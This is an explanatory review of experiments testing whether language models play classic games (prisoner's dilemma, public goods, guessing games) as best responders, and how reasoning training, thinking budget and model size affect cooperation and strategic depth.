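# How reasoning training and scale shift language models toward game-theoretic best response

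## What best response means and how language models are tested for it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what the others decide. Economists use it to study firms that set prices and bidders at auctions. They usually assume that each player picks the action that gives that player the best result, given what the others do, but people often behave differently. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games to see how closely they fit this assumption, and whether the fit improves when developers train models to reason at length or make them larger.

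The terms "best response" and "equilibrium" are easy to confuse, and interpreting much of the evidence depends on distinguishing them.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. In experiments, payoffs are usually points, chips or dollars. The payoffs of a two-player game fit into a table called the payoff matrix, in which one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column.

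A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff (the average, weighted by probability), given what the others do or what the player believes they will do. A *dominant strategy* gives the highest payoff whatever the other players do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict their actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

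Take a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The table shows what the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable here. If the row player chooses Top, the column player chooses Right and pays nothing. The row player then prefers Bottom, the column player switches to Left to pay 1 instead of 2, and the row player switches back to Top. The equilibrium requires each player to use a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the row player plays Top with probability p. This earns an average of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Right. The column player will pick whichever is smaller, so the row player does best where the two are equal, at p = 1/4, and earns an average of 1.5 either way. By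 the same calculation, the column player should play Left and Right half the time each. These two mixed strategies form the equilibrium, and 1.5 is the value of the game.

*Regret* is the payoff a player loses by taking an action instead of the best one available. *Exploitability* is how much the players could gain in total by switching to best responses, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Say the row player always plays Bottom while the column player goes on mixing equally. The row player averages 1.5 and would get no more from Top, so that regret is zero. The column player could move to Left for good and pay 1 instead of 1.5. Exploitability is therefore 0.5. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, use this measure, which for a payoff matrix A, a row strategy x and a column strategy y comes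 to

exploitability = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ

or the most the row player could earn against y, less the least the column player could pay against x. In the example that is 1.5 − 1. To compare games with different stakes they divide by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoff, which turns 0.5 into 0.083, and they count anything below 0.10 as a success. A row player who never mixes at all would pass that test in this particular game, so a success rate for equilibrium play means little without its cut-off.

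The player who always chooses Bottom is also making a best response. Against an opponent at equilibrium, every action in the equilibrium mixture has the same expected payoff, so failing to mix doesn't hurt the player until the opponent notices and adapts. A model can therefore get the full value of a game against an equilibrium opponent without being able to produce the equilibrium mixture itself.

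Now let the column player stray and choose Left four times in five. Top earns 2.4 on average and Bottom 1.2, so the best response is Top every time. The equilibrium mixture still earns its 1.5, as it does against anything in this game, and leaves 0.9 on the table. It is the safe choice. Top is the profitable one, provided the belief about the opponent is right; if the column player switches to Right, Top earns nothing. A departure from equilibrium may therefore be a blunder or a good reading of a weak opponent, and only knowledge of the opponent settles which. (Economists also have theories for players who fall somewhat short of best response, among them level-k reasoning, where players think only a few steps ahead, and quantal response, where better actions are likelier but errors still occur.)

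In games with several equilibria, players can also fail to reach one even when each best responds to a reasonable guess about the other. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Going to the opera together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the football together. If they can't communicate, each may guess sensibly where the other will go and still end up alone. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ten classic games ten times each and counted how often two copies of a model reached equilibrium. OpenAI's o1, an early model with reasoning training, did so in 49 of 50 runs of the games in which players take turns. In the three coordination games, it did so in 12 of 30 runs, compared with 22 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had no such training. That gap is weak evidence that o1 is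 the worse reasoner, because the equilibrium rate in a coordination game depends heavily on whether both copies happen to favour the same equilibrium.

### Two social dilemmas

A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Hua and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

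| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) gives the general condition that the payoff is highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Some experiments don't use a payoff matrix. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), two players each get 100 points, to keep or to give to their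 partner, who receives double. The possible results are 300, 200, 100 and 0, in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players each hold 100 points and either keep them or contribute them to a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides evenly. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, a loss of 50 no matter what the others do, so keeping the points is the dominant strategy. But each contribution also gives 50 points to each of the other three players. Each player therefore ends with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if none do. A lone free-rider gets the highest payoff, 250 points, while the three contributors end with 150 each.

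Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the general rule for a group of N players who start with e points each, contribute amounts c, and see the pool multiplied by α:

payoff of player i = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + … + c_N) / N

Each point a player gives returns α/N points to that player, here 2/4. The dilemma exists when α is more than 1, so that giving increases the group's total, and less than N, so that the giver gets back less than they gave.

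All of this holds for a *one-shot game*, which the players play once. In a *repeated game*, the same players meet again, so defecting in one round may lead others to stop cooperating in later rounds, and defecting may not be the best response.

Finding the dominant strategy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is easy, since it only requires comparing two pairs of numbers. A model that cooperates may have missed that strategy, or may have found it and given weight to something besides its own points. The cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which a model cooperates) does not distinguish these cases. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can act on a stated goal. Each model was assigned a preference, such as fairness, self-interest or altruism, and then chose between two ways of splitting money with a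 passive recipient. OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the option that fitted its assigned preference in 119 of 120 trials. The older GPT-3, when told to be altruistic, did so in only 1 of 30. GPT-4 could evidently act on the goal in its instructions, but these trials don't show what it pursues when its instructions contain no goal.

### Putting a game to a model

To test a language model on a game, the experimenter has to describe the game in text. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, turned each payoff matrix into a few plain sentences of rules, added the history of play so far, and asked for a choice. A program then added both players' answers to the history and asked again, for ten rounds. They named the options F and J, since words like "cooperate" and "defect" would have revealed which game it was. Even neutral labels can distort the result.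 Fan and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured an action named U over one named V, so they ran every game with the payoffs assigned to the labels both ways.

More recent tests use different formats. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates new two-player betting games with cards and gives the model a full rulebook. On each turn, the model also gets everything a player in its seat could have observed and a menu of legal moves. It replies in JSON, a structured format that another program can read. If the program cannot read the answer, it plays a random legal move, which happened in at most 0.33% of moves. Nie and colleagues give the model only a grid of numbers and ask for probabilities, where other tests ask for a move. A single answer then contains a full mixed strategy for each player, from which exploitability can be calculated. When a model only names moves, researchers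 have to estimate its mixture, if it has one, from many repetitions.

A model can score badly on these tests for reasons other than poor strategy. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave a readable answer only 8% of the time under their strict format, so they don't treat its near-zero score as a measure of reasoning. Fontana and colleagues quizzed their models on the rules, each player's move in a given round, and the running totals. With the final prompt, most answers were 80 to 100% accurate. With an earlier prompt that left out the totals, Meta's Llama 2 did much worse on questions about them because it had to add up the whole history itself.

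Prompts also differ in whether they state a goal. Fontana and colleagues told models to collect as many points as possible in the long run, and Shadarevian and colleagues told them to maximise expected chips. Under such instructions, choosing an action with a lower payoff is an error. Li and Shirado stated no goal and told models that future interaction was uncertain, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out. In these two studies, a model that gives points away is not violating its instructions.

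To score best response on its own, the experimenter must fix the opponent's strategy and tell the model what it is. Shadarevian and colleagues had language models write complete strategy programs for 20 of their games, with a readable description of the opponent's program in the prompt. In five games they could compute the exact best response, and they scored play from 0, the worst possible response, to 1, the best. They separately measured play against equilibrium opponents in 27 games small enough to solve.

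### Training, thinking budget, scale and generation

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then tune it to answer helpfully. *Reasoning training* adds a further stage, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model works through problems at length and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as a mathematical verifier or a run of the model's code. The trained model produces long intermediate work before it answers. In the preprint of their study, Li and Shirado report an average response time of 25.89 seconds for o1, against 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. In a game, the model can use this intermediate work to go through the matrix cell by cell and consider the other player's position. But rewarding correct mathematics doesn't specify how much another player's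 points should count, so the effect on cooperation has to be tested by experiment. In Li and Shirado's games, cooperation fell.

The *thinking budget* is the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers, and experimenters can change it without retraining the model. Li and Shirado ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 6,144 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of one) and with thinking switched off. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high settings. Shadarevian and colleagues dealt identical cards to low-effort and high-effort versions of the same model, against the same opponent, so that only the budget and chance could make their winnings differ. Experimenters can also get a model without reasoning training to deliberate a little by asking it to write out its steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

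*Scale* is a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Companies seldom publish it for their leading models, so clean comparisons of scale mostly require models whose parameters are public. *Generation* is a model's release date, used as a proxy for everything the developer changed since earlier models, including the data and the tuning. Both differ from general capability, which researchers estimate from benchmark scores.

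Reasoning training, the amount of thinking, scale and model generation tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o1, released that December, OpenAI changed the training, the amount of thinking and the generation. Li and Shirado plausibly assume that the two models share their foundations. Their comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off is better controlled because it uses one trained model, but for that reason it measures only the effect of the thinking budget, not the effect of the training. Fontana and colleagues found a difference that neither scale nor reasoning training explains. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters, both without reasoning training. Llama 2 forgave opponents who defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 exploited nearly everyone and cooperated only with opponents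 who always cooperated.

### How models played before reasoning training

Early models often failed to find a best response even in very small games, and they erred in different directions. Fan and colleagues used a two-by-two game in which the opponent has a dominant strategy, so a player only has to spot that strategy and respond to it. When they asked GPT-4 directly for its move, it was right 0 to 10% of the time, depending on the payoffs. When they made it predict the opponent's move first, it predicted almost perfectly but then often ignored or revised its prediction, and was right 60 to 75% of the time. When they told it the opponent's move, it was right every time. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 needed about three rounds to beat an opponent who always played the same move, and neither GPT-4 nor the two older models did better than chance against one who played a single move 70% of the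 time. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that it failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated in the Battle of the Sexes. In Fontana and colleagues' hundred-round games, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people usually are. Across the ten games of Hua and colleagues, GPT-4o reached equilibrium about a third of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet just under half and Claude 3 Opus 59%, compared with 78% for o1. All of these models are several generations old. By 2026, in Shadarevian and colleagues' far more complicated card games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played within sampling error of the exact best response once they had the opponent's strategy.

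## Three views of what greater capability does to strategic play

Models have become far better at finding best responses since GPT-4, but researchers disagree about how to interpret this change and how far it extends. On the *optimiser view*, more capable models increasingly play as classical game theory predicts. On the *developer view*, models from different companies are reaching similar levels of skill, but each company's training determines how willing its models are to cooperate. On the *narrow-skill view*, much of the measured skill depends on famous games and convenient answer formats, and larger models don't reliably have more of it. Parts of these views are compatible.

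### The optimiser view

The idea that machines would fit economic theory better than people do is older than language models. Critics had long complained that game theory assumes players far more rational than any human. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, accepted the complaint but suggested that "hyper-rationality" might be a reasonable assumption about software, which presumably computes much better than people.

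One of Varian's examples is the Vickrey auction, in which each bidder submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 7, a bid of 10 wins and gains 3, and no other bid gains more. If the best rival bid is 12, the only way to win is to overpay by 2. Bidding the true value is therefore the dominant strategy. A program can work this out, so an auction designer has more reason to expect truthful bids from programs than from people. But Varian also noted that computing power doesn't guarantee good strategy. If a selling program accepts any offer above its owner's minimum price, a buyer can start at zero, raise the offer in small steps, and get the item for barely more than the minimum.

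Twenty years later, Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI research as a whole. They described the field as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and called the synthetic version *machina economicus*. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that economics and AI share the idea of rationality, since AI researchers also ask what the objectives are, what to optimise and what they know about the world.

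Neither article was about language models. Nobody specifies a payoff for a language model to maximise, so the optimiser view applies only if there is some reason to expect the model to behave like *machina economicus*. Kader and Lee (2025) offer reasoning training as that reason in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They define strategic reasoning as choosing the optimal action by predicting and adapting to what others do, and claim it was "virtually absent" from language models until developers introduced reasoning models.

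The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting what other players will do. In some of Kader and Lee's games, models without reasoning training could name the best response when given the other players' choices, but did badly when they had to predict them. A reasoning model can use its intermediate work to make that prediction. Its training also strengthens habits such as breaking a problem into parts, trying alternatives and noticing mistakes, which are as useful in games as in proofs. Kader and Lee compare this to playing a game repeatedly with feedback, which improved even their standard models' play.

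Errors should then become rarer. The quantal response model gives this a precise form. A player chooses action *a* with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where U is the expected payoff of an action, the sum covers every available action b, and λ is the precision parameter. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator pays 5 and cooperating pays 3, a player with λ = 0 defects half the time. At λ = 0.5 the rate is 73%, and at λ = 2 it is 98%. The optimiser view amounts to the claim that λ rises with capability, together with the number of steps ahead that a model considers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models do become more deterministic as they become more capable. That is only weak support, because a deterministic player can make the same mistake every time,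 and in a game whose equilibrium requires mixing, determinism is itself a departure from equilibrium.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reject the optimiser view after setting out the general case for it. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, and economists describe decision-makers the same way. Several experiments have also found that language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Hadfield and Koh write that it is therefore tempting to conclude that existing economic models need only new labels.

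Their most serious objection is that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. They compare the problem to an incomplete contract, because a developer cannot fully specify a reward, just as an employer cannot write down what a worker should do in every situation. They add that small departures from the theory can have large effects once several players respond to each other. In the previous section's zero-sum game, for example, if the column player plays Left even slightly more often than equal mixing requires, Top becomes the row player's only best response. Part of their case is dated, since it rests on poor test scores by models from 2024, and they themselves warned that findings about current models might not hold for later ones.

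They also point out that the classical prediction may differ for software. If two programs can read each other's code before they play, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player could submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, and neither would gain by submitting a different one. The experiments described so far did not let models read each other's code, so defection remained the dominant strategy.

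Defenders of the optimiser view can answer the objection about unknown goals by limiting their claim to cases where the instructions state a goal. GPT-4 could already act on an assigned preference in 2023, and a more capable model should do so more accurately. This narrower claim is hard to dismiss, but it no longer predicts what a model will do when the instructions do not state a goal, as in several of the cooperation experiments.

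Of these authors, only Kader and Lee make a general claim about language models. Their claim is about how strategic reasoning emerged, not whether play will keep approaching equilibrium. They expect that standard models released after the first reasoning models may acquire some of the skill, for example by training on reasoning models' output. If so, the gap between standard and reasoning models should narrow, and later comparisons will understate the effect of reasoning training.

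### The developer view

A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows that skill at reasoning and willingness to cooperate are separate in principle. Suppose a model gives each of its partner's points 0.8 of the weight of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The model should cooperate whatever its partner does, although cooperation is never a best response if only its own points count. If it becomes better at reasoning, it will cooperate more reliably. With a weight below two thirds, the same reasoning would lead it to defect against a cooperator. So even a perfect reasoner's cooperation rate depends on how much weight it gives its partner's points, which the payoff matrix doesn't specify.

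Affonso (2026) argues in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that how much a model cooperates depends mainly on its developer. This is meant as a general claim, and it is based on 25 models from seven developers in 38 well-known games. Developers pretrain their models on text that contains much the same mathematics and logic, which would explain why models from different companies have similar strategic skill. The companies then tune them differently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that human evaluators would score highly. Constitutional AI, which Affonso associates with Anthropic, trains it towards answers that fit a set of written principles. Companies share a standard for the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but not for how generous a model should be to a stranger in a game.

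If this is right, a buyer can learn little from capability scores about how a model will treat a negotiating partner, and a new version from the same company may behave quite differently from the old one. Affonso reports that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. But Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its cheaper ones, and Affonso suggests that larger models may be better able to represent the cooperative norms in their training text.

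The argument is weak where it claims that tuning causes cooperation. Affonso compared finished commercial models and acknowledges that such data cannot identify the mechanism. Companies also differ in their pretraining data, reasoning training and model sizes. A cleaner test would tune copies of one pretrained model in different ways and have them all play the same games.

### The narrow-skill view

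A model can answer correctly in a prisoner's dilemma without comparing any payoffs, because its training text contains the game's name next to the solution thousands of times. Nie and colleagues tried to separate recall from calculation by removing the names and generating new payoff grids. Their model's success fell sharply, and fell further as the grids grew. Solved examples made it do worse on the small grids, which they take as a sign that it was matching templates instead of calculating.

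They distinguish recall and calculation from the ability to write the answer down. A model that has to return a probability for each of twelve actions may choose sensible weights and still produce a list that the scoring program can't read. Training on somewhat larger games improved their model's strategies on seven-by-seven grids, but at twelve by twelve it stopped producing readable answers. A score that combines strategy and readability could therefore fall while the strategy improved.

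*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how deeply 22 models reasoned about other players and found that size alone did not determine the result. In most of its games, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored higher than the 405-billion-parameter version. Asking models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. Even Kader and Lee, whose thesis supports the opposite view, found that reasoning models did much worse on a variant of a famous guessing game in which the logic leads to higher guesses instead of lower ones. They suspect that the models had mostly seen the usual version in training.

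Together, these findings suggest that a rising score on standard games may measure familiarity with those games, and that neither more parameters nor a prompt to think harder will necessarily extend the skill to new ones. None of these researchers argues for the whole position. Nie and colleagues call theirs "a testbed result, not a universal claim", and most of their evidence comes from one model with 9 billion parameters. They also found that training on two-by-two and three-by-three grids improved play on larger ones, so models can learn to calculate approximate equilibria. Jia and colleagues' result concerns model size, and their top performers were mostly reasoning models, which fits the optimiser view. The near-perfect responses that Shadarevian and colleagues found in newly generated card games are also hard to explain as recall. A defender of the narrow-skill view would have to say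 that finding a best response to a described opponent is easier than computing an equilibrium, which is true, or that the skill of the best models in 2026 has become less narrow.

### Where the views disagree

The most basic disagreement is over whether models calculate their answers or recall them. The optimiser view depends on calculation, because a model that only recalls solutions will fail when the payoffs change. The developer view depends on this less. Affonso's games were all standard ones, and although neutral labels hid their names, a model could still recognise the pattern of payoffs. If every model was trained on the same textbooks, their scores might converge because they recall the same answers. Newly generated games test this better than famous ones, provided the answer format is simple enough that formatting errors don't determine the score.

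Li and Shirado found that models cooperated less when they reasoned. The optimiser view predicts this result in a one-shot dilemma if models pursue their own points. On the developer view, reasoning helps a model act on whatever priorities its tuning gave it, so the effect should differ between developers and might be absent or reversed for some. A good test would vary the thinking budget of a single trained model and repeat the experiment with models from several developers.

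Even if reasoning does lower cooperation, the lower rate may not be a best response when the game is repeated. Suppose a model plays ten rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. Defecting throughout earns 14 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. If reasoning training led the model to defect from the start against this partner, it moved the model away from best response. The optimiser view therefore predicts low cooperation in some games and high cooperation in others, so the average cooperation rate across games can't confirm or refute it.

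The same problem arises when asking whether newer models are all moving in one direction. Affonso found that cooperation fell over successive OpenAI models and rose over successive Google models, and treats this as evidence that developers determine how much their models cooperate. These opposite trends would count heavily against the optimiser view if best response required the same cooperation rate everywhere, but the best response depends on the opponent. Google's newest models cooperated for much of a ten-round game and then always defected in the last round, which is close to the best response to a partner who copies. Affonso also interprets the last-round defection as a sign that the models had learned the logic of a game with a known end. The rise at Google may therefore reflect better strategic play as well as different tuning, and separating the two requires knowing which opponents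 each model faced and what it could have earned against them.

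## How many steps ahead models reason about other players

To choose a best response, a model that isn't told what its opponents will do has to predict it, and a good prediction may have to account for the opponents' own predictions. Behavioural economists measure how many steps of this reasoning people take by fitting models of limited foresight to their choices, and researchers have now done the same with language models. On the optimiser view, the number of steps should rise with reasoning training.

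### Levels and steps in the guessing game

The standard test is a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50. A level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1, so

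guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

This gives 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9 for levels 1 to 4. The guesses approach 0, which is the only equilibrium.

People don't start at 0. The subjects in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment guessed about 37 on average. Suppose a player faces ten opponents who average 36. A guess of x brings the total to 360 + x, so it hits the target exactly when

x = (2/3) × (360 + x) / 11

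which gives 31x = 720, or x ≈ 23.2. A player who guesses 0 puts the target at 21.8 and loses to any opponent whose guess lies between 0 and 43.6. The equilibrium answer wins only if the opponents are also close to equilibrium. More steps therefore don't always mean better play, since the ideal number is one more than the opponents take.

(The level-k formula ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. Against ten opponents at 50, the exact answer is 32.3, not 33.3. Economists accept the approximation because many numbers can win, as long as no opponent is closer.)

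The *cognitive hierarchy* model drops the assumption that all opponents are exactly one level below. A step-k player believes that they are a mixture of all the lower steps, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

sₖ = (2/3) × Σ f(j)sⱼ / Σ f(j), with f(j) = e^(−τ) τʲ / j!

Here sₖ is the guess at step k, s₀ is 50, and both sums run from j = 0 to k − 1. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player believes that 40% of opponents are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. That player expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, while a level-2 player would guess 22.2. Researchers choose the τ that makes the observed guesses most likely and interpret it as the average number of steps. A level-k fit instead gives the share of answers at each level.

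*Truncated quantal response equilibrium* adds errors. The number of steps again has a Poisson distribution with mean τ, but players choose by the quantal response rule from the previous section, with precision λ = γk:

P(a) = Σₖ f(k) × exp(γk·Uₖ(a)) / Σ_b exp(γk·Uₖ(b))

Uₖ(a) is the payoff that a step-k player expects from action a. The second parameter, γ, sets how sharply players favour better actions. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a step-1 player assumes its opponent chooses at random, so it expects 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. With γ = 1, it defects 82% of the time. If γ is zero, players at every step choose at random, so τ cannot be estimated from any amount of data. If τ and γ both grow without limit, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

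### Standard and reasoning models compared

Kader and Lee compared a standard model and a reasoning model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They collected 100 independent responses from each model in each condition and took human data from published experiments. The table gives their cognitive hierarchy estimates of τ.

| | Guessing game, 11 players | Guessing game, 2 players | Guessing game with separate targets | Money request game |
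|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

In the 11-player game, each developer's reasoning model scored more than a step above its standard model. Some individual estimates are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4 runs from 0 to 4.23. The estimate for people is 0.00, even though Kader and Lee describe them as typically a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, with a few at equilibrium. How people compare with the models also depends on the experiment. When the instructions didn't specify the number of players, people averaged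 3.01 steps, more than every model except o1-preview.

The figure of 7.09 for o1-preview probably doesn't mean seven rounds of thinking about the opponent. With two players, the target is one third of the sum of the guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess. A guess of 0 therefore can't lose, and a player who notices this can choose 0 without working through those rounds.

Reasoning more steps ahead than people do doesn't guarantee beating them. Against ten opponents who average 36, a level-4 guess of 9.9 misses the target by 12.5, while a level-2 guess of 22.2 misses by 1. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites an experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18 and people guessed 37. A guess of 18 would beat most of those people, but it is about five too low.

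In the game with separate targets, each of the two players has their own range and multiplier. For example, the first player may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half the second's guess, while the second may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first's. At level 0 they guess the middle of their ranges, 500 and 300. At level 1 the first guesses 150, and the second guesses 500 because the target of 750 is out of range. The first player guesses 250, 112.5 and 187.5 at levels 2 to 4, and eventually settles at the equilibrium of 100 at higher levels. Payoffs fall with distance from the target, so every guess by the opponent has exactly one best response.

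This game separates predicting an opponent's guess from calculating a reply. Kader and Lee left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash because they nearly always gave the wrong reply even when told the opponent's guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could calculate the reply but played mostly at levels 0 and 1, which suggests that it had trouble predicting the opponent. o1-preview chose the equilibrium more often than people did in 12 of the game's 16 versions, Claude Sonnet 4 in 10, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.

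Reasoning models did much worse in the money request game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the safe choice (level 0). The best response to 20 is 19 (level 1), the best response to 19 is 18 (level 2), and so on. Most people asked for 18 or 17 (levels 2 and 3). Many answers from o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 looked like level 0 or random choice, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came close to the human distribution of levels.

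No single request is an equilibrium here, so the players have to mix, asking for 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests then earns 20 on average. Kader and Lee count 15 and anything lower as random, so they would classify a model that mixed exactly as the equilibrium requires as partly random. They don't test for that mixture, so this game is better evidence about level-k reasoning than about equilibrium play.

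The results support the claim that reasoning models predict other players better than standard models do, at least among models from 2023 to 2025. They don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because each reasoning model was also newer than the standard model it was compared with.

### Depth and model size

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the published version of the study discussed in the previous section, Jia, Yuan and colleagues fitted truncated quantal response equilibrium to 22 models in 13 small games, with 30 trials per game. The games included prisoner's dilemmas, games of opposed interests, and games in which players don't know which of two payoff tables applies. Reasoning models led in nearly every game. OpenAI's o3-mini had or tied for the highest τ in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. In another game, which had published human data, six models scored higher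 than people.

The prompt asked for a choice without thinking, which put the standard models at a disadvantage because reasoning models think before they answer anyway. When Jia and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in the baseline competitive game, Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26, but GPT-4o fell from 1.54 to 0.51. GPT-4o had started from a mistaken assumption about its opponent and reasoned from it at length.

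They conclude that scale alone does not determine performance because some small models beat large ones. A 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite had the highest τ of any model in the baseline prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored above the 405-billion version in eight of the 13 games. A 70-billion-parameter Llama further trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored above the 405-billion Llama in every game except the three competitive ones. This last result fits the idea that reasoning training matters more than size.

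The smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models had the higher τ in eight games, but in five of them the fitted equation predicted its choices no better than chance. In those five games, the higher τ is weak evidence that the smaller model reasons more steps ahead. One of them is the baseline competitive game, where the smaller model's τ was 1.30 and the larger model's was 0.99, but only the larger model's fit was clearly better than chance.

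A high τ can also be misleading. In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, a level-1 player and a level-10 player both defect. Only level-0 players are assumed to choose at random, and their share is e^(−τ), so a language model that defects in all 30 trials gets a high τ for being consistent. The same happens in the two games with an uncertain payoff table. The first row has a higher payoff in both tables, whatever the opponent does, so players don't need to think about the opponent. Five models share the top score of 4.225 in both games, which shows at most that they reliably found a dominant strategy.

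Jia and colleagues also found that longer reasoning didn't go with better play. In the baseline competitive game, DeepSeek-R1 used about 11,000 tokens per answer and had a τ of 0.08, while o1 used about 7,700 and had a τ of 4.74. In the baseline cooperation game, R1 tied for the lead with under 1,800 tokens. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models usually reasoned. o1 looked for the action with the best worst case, which suits games where the players' interests conflict, whereas R1 assumed that its opponent would pursue its own payoff. But the experiment didn't set the length of reasoning, and the models may have reasoned longest on the games that were hardest for them. Testing whether more reasoning helps would require varying the thinking budget.

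### Games that can reveal depth

A test of reasoning depth needs a game in which each depth leads to a different action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, formalize this condition and show that common games fail it. Suppose two players each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-1 player claims whatever the level-0 player leaves. A level-2 player claims whatever the level-1 player leaves, which is the same as the level-0 claim, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

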